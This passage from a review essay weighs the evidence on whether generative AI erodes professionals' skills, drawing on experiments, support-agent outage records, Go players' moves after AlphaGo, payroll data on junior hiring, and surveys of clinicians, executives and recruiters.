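Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm after AI was removed. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, such as one at a cafeteria, and a report with a figure and a table. Participants had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant.

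The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83, which closed three quarters of the gap between the two groups. Everyone then answered three questions without AI. More educated participants did about equally well whether or not they had used the assistant. Less educated participants scored slightly higher if they had used it, by 0.17 standard deviations, about a seventh of their gain on the task itself.

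This is weaker evidence about skill than the other experiments, because the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on. They had to state its cause, interpret the same figure and recall a fact. The improvement came entirely from stating the cause, which AI users had often just seen the assistant identify. A participant who never found the cause could not report it afterwards, however much she had learned from trying. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the result "carry-over" rather than learning. To measure learning, they would have had to give everyone a new business problem.

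Participants who asked the assistant for a lot of help wrote equally good answers whether they spent more or less time than the typical AI user. But on the later questions, those who had spent more time scored 0.73 standard deviations above a reference group who had neither asked for much help nor spent much time, while those who had spent less time scored only 0.07 above it. A manager who read only the original answers could not have told which employees understood the problem. However, participants chose how long to spend, so more conscientious people may have both taken longer and remembered more.

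Experiments like this also depend on the comparison group not using AI. Cruces and colleagues suspected that 13% of their comparison group had used it. Shen and Tamkin found that at least a quarter of the comparison group used AI in two of their pilot studies, so they switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Consultants doing data science

In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, invited its consultants to attempt work it normally gives to data scientists. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the results for the 487 who completed the experiment. Each did two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning data with Python code, answering questions about statistics, and building a model to predict football results. Half, chosen at random, had ChatGPT and were trained to use it. The others were trained to use Google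 and websites where programmers share answers. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with them but could not solve them on its own.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. They did about as well on coding as 44 data scientists who worked without AI. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than the others.

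BCG asked in its account of the experiment whether generative AI could help workers expand their capabilities, and answered with "an unequivocal yes". This is right about assisted performance, but the firm would be mistaken to treat these consultants as trained data scientists, because they could do the work only while they had the tool.

The consultants with ChatGPT also did no worse than the others on the questions, so the experiment is not evidence that AI harmed anyone's skill. Most had little or no coding experience, so they had little data-science skill to lose. The comparison group struggled with the tasks and may have learned as little from struggling as the others did from ChatGPT. Five questions are also a crude measure, and a consultant could probably have answered one of them, on the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, before the experiment. If the researchers had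 asked everyone to clean another dataset without AI, they might have found a difference in either direction.

Using ChatGPT gave consultants a mistaken impression of its abilities. After the experiment, Wiles and colleagues asked all participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems. For the problems it could not solve, the consultants who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other participants did.

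### Changing how people get help

People who ask AI for explanations may differ from people who ask it for answers, so researchers have to assign the type of help themselves to learn whether the way people use AI matters.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Bastani and colleagues tested how nearly 1,000 high-school students performed in mathematics after AI was removed. Some students practised with a chatbot that could give them answers, and others with a tutor that guided them through the problems. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in ordinary lessons. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The trial is therefore good evidence that a better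 design can prevent the harm, but not that the tutor taught more than ordinary lessons.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how many points participants lost for using help. The 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again. One group had no help. The other two groups could press a button that revealed the position of one object, with 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on the group, deducted from the one point they earned for each solved puzzle.

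All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, by 1.95 correct objects a minute in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The group with cheap help improved about two thirds as much as the group with none. At the end, people in that group placed as many objects correctly as the others did, but took longer. As in the tax example, people who had help learned less, but nobody lost a skill.

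The evidence is weak, however. Wu and colleagues call the difference in help requests between the two prices significant, but it would not pass the usual statistical threshold. Neither would the difference in improvement between the cheap-help and no-help groups. One reason may be that 33 of the 82 people who could have asked for help never did, which made the groups more alike than intended.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. This suggests that when people ask matters more than how often. Employers could have juniors attempt a problem before opening the assistant, much as the radiologists studied by Lebovitz and colleagues formed an opinion before seeing the program's. But the participants chose when to ask, so, as with Shen and Tamkin's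 patterns, the timing may not have caused the improvement.

A longer study followed students in chess clubs for three months. *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports that students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who got help only when the system decided to give it improved by 64%. Bastani, who also worked on this study, compares the temptation to ask for help to the temptation to keep snacking. INSEAD Knowledge reports that beginners and advanced players both relied on the tutor too much, and that unrestricted access slowed the learning of even the most motivated students. If the same is true of professionals, an employer who tells staff to use AI thoughtfully will achieve less than one who chooses a tool that limits when it gives help.

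The school trial and the chess study are fairly strong evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers determined what kind of help people got. The two studies support the way Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues, interpreted their own findings, but they cannot show how large the effect was in those experiments.

### Wrong answers given with AI

People often cite another experiment at the Boston Consulting Group as evidence of deskilling. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants, some of whom used OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. On a set of 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. The researchers also designed a business case that the model would get wrong unless the consultant combined figures from a spreadsheet with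 evidence from interviews. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI solved the case, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

These consultants had not lost any skill. The researchers assigned the AI at random, so about 84.5% of the consultants who had it would presumably have solved the case without it. They still knew how to combine figures with interviews, but many accepted a convincing wrong answer, which is automation bias. Tsipursky also notes that the experiment did not show any loss of skill.

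Researchers have to test people without AI to distinguish automation bias from skill erosion. Suppose consultants who once solved 85% of a certain type of case have used AI for two years and now solve 65% when its advice is wrong. Researchers then give them equally hard cases without AI. If they solve 85%, they have kept their skill and the problem is how they treat the AI's advice. If they solve 65%, their skill has declined. A score of 75% would suggest both.

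The employer's response should depend on the result. Consultants who have kept their skill may only need to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Those who have lost it need practice, because their own view would often be wrong too.

Automation bias could also turn into skill erosion over time, if consultants who accept every answer stop working through cases themselves.

### Short sessions, beginners and chat assistants

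Participants took about 13 to 15 minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiments, 21 minutes in Cruces and colleagues', and about an hour in Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers. In most of these experiments, they took the test immediately afterwards. In the invented example from earlier, a veteran who stops practising altogether loses 10 points in a year, or about 0.03 points a day, which is far too little to detect over such short periods.

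Most studies of longer use were done in schools. Trattner cites research on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months, in which students who adopted AI got higher marks for homework and lower marks in closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the result depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between them. Trattner also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made better decisions with AI and, once it was removed, performed about as well as those who had never had it.

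Nearly all of the participants were new to the task or had no professional stake in it. Even the programmers and consultants were doing something outside their experience. The experiments therefore provide fairly direct evidence about how professionals learn new skills with AI, but almost none about whether they keep their existing skills. An employer could study this by randomly choosing which experienced staff get a new tool first and testing everyone without it a year later. Without such experiments, researchers have had to rely on unplanned events, such as outages that left customer-support agents without their AI tool, or on observational studies like those of colonoscopy.

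Most of these participants used an assistant that answered questions, while many professionals now use agents, which carry out a whole task from a short instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because writing a question at least makes a programmer think about the problem. This is plausible, since the four programmers who had the assistant write all their code worked much as people do with an agent, and they averaged 39% on the quiz.

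A programmer who uses an agent mainly gives it instructions and reviews the result. How much she learns would depend largely on how much reviewing teaches, which none of these experiments measured separately. To test this, a researcher could have one group write a program and another review a finished one that contains errors, then ask both to write and repair a new program without AI.

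## Company records and labour-market data

Employers' computer records cover months or years of work, much longer than an afternoon experiment can. Most of these records show how people perform with AI assistance. They show how much skill people have retained only where people have to work without the tool, as support agents did when their company's AI assistant crashed, and as professional Go players do in every game.

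### Support agents during outages

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American seller of business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small American firms with payroll problems or lost passwords. A chat took about 40 minutes, and the agent spent much of that time finding out what was wrong.

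From late 2020, the company gave some agents an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models. During each chat, it suggested replies and technical documents based on the conversation, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company could train only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got the assistant in different months. This let the researchers compare agents with and without it, while adjusting for the time of year and each agent's experience.

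Agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15% increase from 1.97. Managers chose who got it first, which could have biased the comparison, but 22 agents the company picked at random for a pilot improved by a similar amount. The weakest fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems, while the best fifth resolved no more than before. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that when Alibaba randomly assigned an assistant to some of its support agents, customers' ratings rose most for the agents they had previously rated lowest.

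All these gains came while the assistant was running. To find out whether agents had learned anything, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system with a load test, and almost no chats received suggestions.

During outages, agents' chats were roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before they first used the assistant, whereas a loss of skill should have made them longer. The gain grew with exposure. Agents who had used the assistant for three months were faster during an outage than before they had it, while those who had used it for one month were hardly faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved quickly, and those who had mostly ignored them did not improve.

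This is one of the few tests of unassisted performance in ordinary work, but it is rough. It measures only time, because the researchers did not know which individual chats had solved the customer's problem, and an agent can finish sooner by giving a worse answer. The outage estimates also look suspiciously large, since chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before when the assistant was running, and losing it can hardly have made agents faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are noisy and that customers may have brought different problems during outages. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may already have been keener to learn.

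The agents had also continued to get a good deal of practice. Even on a normal day, the assistant made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions it did make. In the simple rule of practice and forgetting given earlier, *p* was therefore well above zero. The result might be different for agents whose tool writes every reply.

The outages are still reasonable evidence against skill erosion among ordinary agents over a few months. They are less informative about the best agents, because the researchers split the outage results by how closely agents had followed the assistant, not by skill.

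### How the best agents' habits reached the others

The assistant's developers trained it on past chats labelled with how long each took, whether it solved the problem, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. Top performers tended, for example, to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. They also knew how to calm angry customers. The model could learn these habits from the text of the chats.

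Novices then saw, during a chat, roughly what a better colleague would have typed. Their managers, who reviewed a few chats a week and often told agents only to work faster, had rarely given such specific advice. The agents' own writing suggests that they absorbed some of what they saw. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of weaker and stronger agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among those with the assistant. For comparison, an agent's own chats from different months scored only about 0.67. Changes in customers' problems could explain some of the convergence.

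This evidence counts against the deskilling thesis in two ways. First, Arnold and Sutton expected novices who relied on a decision aid to miss what their predecessors had learned, but at this company, the novices who relied on the assistant most seem to have learned the most. Second, novices gained tacit knowledge from the assistant without an apprenticeship. In Ide's economic model, a novice's future skill depends on which expert they work beside, but here a novice could pick up some of the best agents' methods while working for a mediocre manager.

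The same transfer may make the best agents less valuable. Their advantage was knowing what to ask and how to say it, and once a novice has that on the screen, an employer has less reason to pay for experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours. They had no data on individual pay, so nobody knows whether the top agents earned less as a result. Lower pay would be a sign of deskilling of work rather than skill erosion.

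There are also hints of a slower problem. The best agents solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems once they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Yet these agents increasingly followed its suggestions, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply is easier than composing a good one. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have fewer good examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the model during the study, but the company's product was fairly stable. When a product changes, somebody has to solve the new problems before a model can learn the solutions. The researchers suggest that companies may need to pay their best people for supplying good examples.

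### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Programs of that strength became available to players over the next year or so. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used another such program, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They studied the first 60 moves of each game and scored each move like this:

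100 − (chance of winning after the program's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the best move would give a player a 60% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 57%, the move scores 97.

The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, by about 0.6 points for an ordinary move. That is a small gain on one move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. The calculation allows for differences between players, so the rise is not simply due to stronger players replacing weaker ones.

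Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the move at which each game's sequence first differed from every earlier game in their records, and this move began to come sooner. These new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before 2016, but only about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

Memorising the program's moves could explain some of the players' improvement, but not all of it. When the researchers removed the 40% of moves that matched the program's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also responded better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

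The study has no comparison group, because every professional could study with the programs. Something else could have changed in 2016, but it would have to explain why players improved so suddenly after decades of very little progress. These records are the best evidence in this debate that experts can get better at unassisted work after a machine surpasses them.

The evidence from Go comes from an unusually favourable setting. Professionals have to play without the program, so it cannot take over any of the practice that counts, and a player who learns nothing from it will lose to one who learns from it. The rules of Go do not change, and feedback is fast. The program can grade any move and show a better one, while an accountant may wait months for the tax office to notice a mistake and a radiologist may never learn whether a reading was correct.

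*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, suggests that people improve when they can observe a program's reasoning. Access to the reasoning is probably not enough by itself, since the Finnish accountants at AccComp could see their program's reasoning by pressing a key but hardly ever did. The bigger difference may be that Go players know they will soon have to play without the program. A barrister who prepares a case with AI but has to answer the judge's questions unaided is in a similar position. Most office workers don't have to work unaided in this way unless their employer arranges it.

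### Two years of developers' logs

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 152 million logged actions by 800 software developers over two years. Half of the developers used an AI assistant. The logs came from programming software made by JetBrains, which also sells an AI assistant and employs several of the researchers.

Developers who used AI wrote and deleted much more code, pasted in more code from elsewhere, and switched more often between activities. Yet in a survey of 62 other professionals who used AI, most reported being more productive and noticed little other change.

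Logs like these record what people do but don't measure what they could do alone. Deleting more code might even be a good sign, because a developer who reads the assistant's code and rejects it as poor is practising judgement, though one who runs it, sees it fail and asks for another version may not be. The developers had also chosen whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gap between the logs and the survey is the more useful finding, because developers who do not notice that they work differently may not notice a change in their skill either.

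Developers are doing a shrinking share of their coding by hand. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its economic index that coding tasks keep moving from chats with its model Claude into more automated workflows. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting software errors accounted for one in ten of the requests that business customers' programs sent to Claude in November 2025. Shen and Tamkin thought that fixing errors had taught their unaided programmers the most.

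### Fewer jobs for beginners

Newcomers can also miss out on practice because nobody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed occupations, there were now 89. If those occupations had kept pace with the rest, there would have been 110:

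89 / 110 − 1 ≈ −19%

The shortfall had grown to 15% by July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar result using different data, which they updated in May 2026. They used online résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms and identified 10,433 firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters, again mainly because hiring slowed. Senior employment showed no such break.

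Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several other possible reasons for young people's worsening prospects. In the firms they could follow from 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. That gap did not change when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it shrank only to 15 points when they allowed for remote work. Leaving out technology firms also made little difference.

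Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the estimate halves, to 9 points, once the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. They point out that this adjustment could remove part of the effect of AI, if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university. But it could also remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Exposed occupations also boomed in 2020, during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have since lost reversed that boom.

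The result may also not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. ADP's sample has few very small firms and relatively many people in exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler, using social media profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite other studies, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread job losses in exposed occupations. These findings are compatible with the payroll records, in which exposed jobs as a whole kept growing and the youngest group makes up less than a tenth of employees.

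Junior hiring began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, which is odd because most firms could not have automated much by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If firms expected too much of AI, the decline could prove temporary. The large firms in these records have probably cut back on beginners in jobs exposed to AI, but AI could have caused anywhere from a small share to most of that cut.

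### From fewer juniors to fewer experts

Several things have to be true before fewer junior jobs lead to less expertise, so these figures alone do not establish the shortage of experts that many people infer from them. No single firm has a strong reason to prevent such a shortage, because other employers would bear much of it.

First, the lost jobs must have been ones the profession needed. Suppose a firm used to hire 100 juniors and eventually made 20 of them seniors. If it now hires 81, it can still fill all 20 senior posts by promoting about 25% of its juniors instead of 20%. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI promoted slightly more of their juniors. The firm's seniors might be a little less able because it would be choosing from a smaller pool. It may also need fewer seniors if AI takes over some of their work.

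For skill to be lost, the young people who were not hired must also have failed to learn the work elsewhere. Some may have joined start-ups, which the main payroll sample leaves out because it follows a fixed set of firms. Research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that AI start-ups employ unusually senior staff, so they may not have hired many of these young people. Others may start later. The payroll records will eventually help to settle this. People who were 23 when ChatGPT appeared are now about 27, and if they never entered the work, the gap should spread to older age groups as they age. By June 2026 the gap was about 5 points for people aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 18 points for the youngest, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

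Employment figures can also understate the damage, because every junior with a job counts as someone in training, even one who spends the day passing on AI's answers.

If expertise does become scarcer, the shortage may be of tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge that graduates bring and makes the tacit knowledge of experienced staff more useful. In their data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The measures are crude, since they mostly reflect how much schooling, experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires. The result for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant after the researchers adjust for the share of graduates, but the result for codified knowledge does not. If the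 researchers are right, employers increasingly want tacit knowledge but offer fewer of the jobs in which beginners acquire it.

### Which tasks are left

Researchers can also ask whether AI takes the harder or the easier parts of a job. Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, estimated how many years of schooling each task in the American economy requires. No official figures exist for single tasks, so they used the education levels of whole occupations to train a model that predicts the figure from a task's description. By their estimate, the average task requires 13.2 years, compared with 14.4 for the average task that people bring to Claude.

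Taking those tasks away would therefore leave simpler work behind. If they made up a quarter of all work, for example, which is an invented share, the rest would average:

(13.2 − 0.25 × 14.4) / 0.75 = 12.8 years

Travel agents would no longer plan tours but would still print tickets and collect payments. Technical writers would no longer analyse new developments in their field but would still draw sketches. Some jobs would lose routine tasks instead. Property managers, for example, would no longer do routine record-keeping but would still negotiate loans and deal with boards. The overall effect is to deskill work.

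This is a thought experiment, and people have not given up these tasks. In just over half of the conversations on Claude's website, users were learning, getting feedback or revising something with Claude, which is closer to augmentation. Anthropic reports that by March 2026 the average conversation was about slightly lower-paid work than before, so a new calculation might find less deskilling.

More fundamentally, schooling is a poor measure of skill. Appel and colleagues themselves mention the task of connecting wires to circuit breakers, which takes expertise but scores low because electricians need little formal education. The measure mostly reflects explicit knowledge, so a job could lose its most academic tasks and still keep nearly all of those that rely on tacit knowledge.

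Job advertisements are better evidence of real change. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that, after 2023, advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do. The firms' advertisements for senior staff showed no similar change, and the firms did not start giving juniors tasks that used to belong to seniors. This suggests that the juniors who do get hired have narrower jobs, without the more advanced practice that might have made up for it. But an advertisement only summarises a job, and a junior may do much that it leaves out.

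Data on pay by age could help decide between the economic models of Asriyan and colleagues and of Autor and Thompson. So far, the payroll records support neither, because base pay has changed at about the same rate across ages and levels of exposure. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and employers are often slow to change salaries.

Records of job requirements over longer periods show no simple trend either, whether in the 1980s dispute over skill or in Autor and Thompson's comparison of job descriptions. All of these measures describe jobs, so they cannot show what a travel agent or a technical writer could still do without AI.

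## What workers and managers report

Surveys and interviews about work and skills also cover recruiters, nurses, lawyers and many others whose unassisted performance nobody has measured. People know fairly well how they spend their day, what worries them and which tasks they refuse to hand over, but they judge their own ability less reliably.

### How much of the thinking people still do

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 real tasks, such as fixing code or preparing a leaflet for diabetic patients, and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

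Respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks, and they were less likely to do so the more confident they were in the AI. In the researchers' statistical model, confidence in the AI has a coefficient of −0.69, so each extra point on the five-point scale multiplies the odds of critical thinking by:

e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

For example, a person with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. One more point of confidence in the AI halves the odds to 0.75, or a chance of about 43%. One more point of confidence in her own ability would instead raise the chance from 60% to about 66%.

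Respondents' general trust in AI did not predict whether they thought critically. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) concludes that the effect of confidence depends on what people are confident about.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may be confident in AI mainly when a task is easy and needs little thought. One respondent, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, saw no need for critical thinking. Reports of critical thinking also cover very different amounts of thought, because the researchers had told respondents that checking the tone of an email could count. A nurse who compared a leaflet with her hospital's guidelines used far more professional knowledge than that.

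Respondents said AI had reduced the effort of thinking in most tasks. They reported less effort in 79% of their ratings for understanding and organising information, but in only 55% for evaluating quality, where they reported more effort in 16%. Less effort does not necessarily mean less skill, or even less thought. Lee and colleagues noticed that some respondents confused using less effort overall with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer.

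The reasons people gave for thinking critically may matter more for their future skill. In their written answers, 116 of the 319 respondents mentioned avoiding bad outcomes, such as faulty code or a professional suspension, and only 13 mentioned developing their skills. Others may have cared about their skills without saying so. But if people check the tools' output mainly because they expect errors, they will probably check less as the tools improve, and lose that practice too.

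A larger survey suggests that many people already do less of the work themselves. *BCG: AI is reshaping jobs faster than companies are reshaping work* (Consultancy.com.au, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents spent more time directing AI than doing the work. For anyone who used to do that work by hand, this would mean a large drop in practice. But BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) shows that about two-thirds of the 11,749 respondents were managers and leaders, many of whom already directed other people's work.

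### Fear for oneself and fear for others

In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report for *Nature*, Lenharo (2026) wrote that 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which Ipsos polled 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026. The report gives the question as "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which doesn't specify whose skills, so the figures could include doctors who were concerned about their students but not about themselves.

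According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the report defines "deskilling" as overreliance on AI that reduces skills and the ability to identify inaccuracies. This definition is also broad, because it combines skill erosion with something close to automation bias.

Doctors are more concerned about trainees losing skills than about losing their own. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 70% of 1,163 physicians were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, 40% were that concerned about their colleagues, and 28% about themselves. The association also reports that 88% were concerned about skill loss, but that figure includes physicians who were only mildly concerned.

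Physicians may worry less about their own skills than about their colleagues' because they overestimate their own resilience, or because each has many colleagues and can reasonably expect some of them to lose skills even if she doesn't. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with more than thirty (21%). The younger group has had less time to consolidate its skills, and many in the older group will retire before a slow decline could matter much.

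Similarly, in the Wolters Kluwer survey, 74% of the clinicians were concerned about deskilling, but 73% were confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the clinicians must have been both concerned and confident. They may think that deskilling is a future danger, or that it mainly threatens others.

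Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that clinicians use to check AI's answers, so the company benefits commercially if they distrust general-purpose chatbots.

### What executives believe they see

In *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) report that half of 70 senior executives were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. All three writers work for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on managing staff, and their article recommends six ways to deal with the problem. This is a reason to be cautious about their interpretation of the answers, though it doesn't make the executives' observations false.

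The sample is also small. Even if BCG had picked the executives at random, the margin of error around one half would be about 12 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 70) ≈ 0.12

Nearly 90% of the executives mentioned staff relying on AI's output without challenging it, and more than half mentioned a weaker sense of ownership. The main difficulty with this evidence is that an executive who sees only a bad analysis cannot tell whether the employee who accepted it was unable to do better, was busy, or thought checking was somebody else's job.

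Another poll combined two of these possibilities in a single question. osna.fm's *Will AI Skills Erosion Force Businesses to Retrain Workforces?* reports that the consultancy Horváth asked executives at 200 companies whether AI causes employees to "unlearn independent thinking" and to trust its answers uncritically, and that 74% agreed. Executives who had noticed only the uncritical trust could not report it separately.

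Executives may be better judges of how juniors develop, because they can compare today's juniors with earlier ones. In BCG's study, 53% said juniors were developing more slowly. But older professionals may remember their own generation too kindly, and juniors' training may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Several changes in the same person

For *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026) interviewed 38 professionals in the Netherlands, most of them early in their careers. The same person could describe learning from AI in one task, staying the same in another and getting worse at a third, a combination that a single survey question would miss. About half also described revaluation, meaning they had changed their minds about which skills mattered. One participant compared losing certain skills to letting one's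 handwriting deteriorate.

Revaluing skills is different from learning new ones. A programmer may decide that writing good instructions for AI now matters more than knowing a programming language in detail, but that doesn't make her good at writing instructions. She may also be wrong if she needs the language to recognise bad code.

About 80% of the participants thought AI could harm professional skills over time, while about 70% described situations in which it had not substantially changed their own. Some of those who reported no change used AI rarely or checked everything it produced. Another had let AI draft a text in an unfamiliar style and said this had been a chance to learn. The researchers count this as skill maintenance because the participant lost nothing, but a beginner who did the same would miss a chance to develop the skill.

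One participant received fewer corrections after using AI to improve their work before review: "Now I only get two notes back". Seniors pass on tacit knowledge partly through corrections, which point out problems a junior didn't know to ask about. AI can therefore improve a junior's draft while weakening their training, and the senior who reads the draft may conclude that the junior is making progress.

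The 22 American recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* also reported both gains and losses. One had learned from ChatGPT how to write an Excel formula and could now write it unaided. Another let AI write her screening questions about unfamiliar technologies, and knew she would have learned far more from proper training. A recruiter with a year's experience worried about becoming unable to do her job without ChatGPT. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and 19 took part, so the interviewees may have had unusually strong views or interesting stories.

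Butollo, Haase and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work*, which draws on expert interviews and a survey of AI users in programming, science and coaching. They found that using and debating AI helped professionals sharpen and value the core of their identity. They argue that a profession is more than a set of tasks because its members have tacit knowledge of how to frame a piece of work and interpret the result.

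This evidence concerns what professionals value, which may differ from what they can do. A scientist may value her judgement more because AI lacks it, even while she exercises that judgement less. The study appeared in November 2025, so it covers weaker tools than today's. Butollo and colleagues also report a concern that cheap, "good enough" automated services could hollow out professions, which could happen even if every professional valued her expertise.

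Some recruiters also came to rely more on tacit judgement, meaning their gut feeling about a candidate. They trusted résumés less because applicants used AI to match them perfectly to the job, and they believed that AI could not judge whether someone would fit a company's culture. But relying more on gut feeling doesn't make it more accurate, and one recruiter admitted that her own bias affected all of her hiring.

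### Where people hold back

Workers' own accounts are good evidence of where they deliberately limit their use of AI, because their reasons rarely appear in computer records. About 40% of the Dutch participants said that using AI infrequently or checking its output had protected their skills. One used it only for small corrections to single lines, and another always assumed that its answer was wrong. These habits should preserve some practice, but their effect on the participants' skills is untested.

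Three recruiters differed on which tasks they would keep from AI. One with 13 years' experience did not trust it to screen candidates, and one with 14 years' experience did not want it used in interviews. The third, who worried about depending on ChatGPT, could not think of any task she shouldn't give it. Three people are too few to show a pattern, but beginners may well find it harder to know which tasks they need to practise.

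Some employers require staff to do some work without AI. According to Goel and colleagues, Shell has juniors frame a problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI, and an Indian bank holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month. In the same study, half of the executives said they were observing deskilling, but only one in ten companies had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against it. At least 40% of the executives must therefore have seen deskilling at a company that had neither.

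### What people overlook or misread

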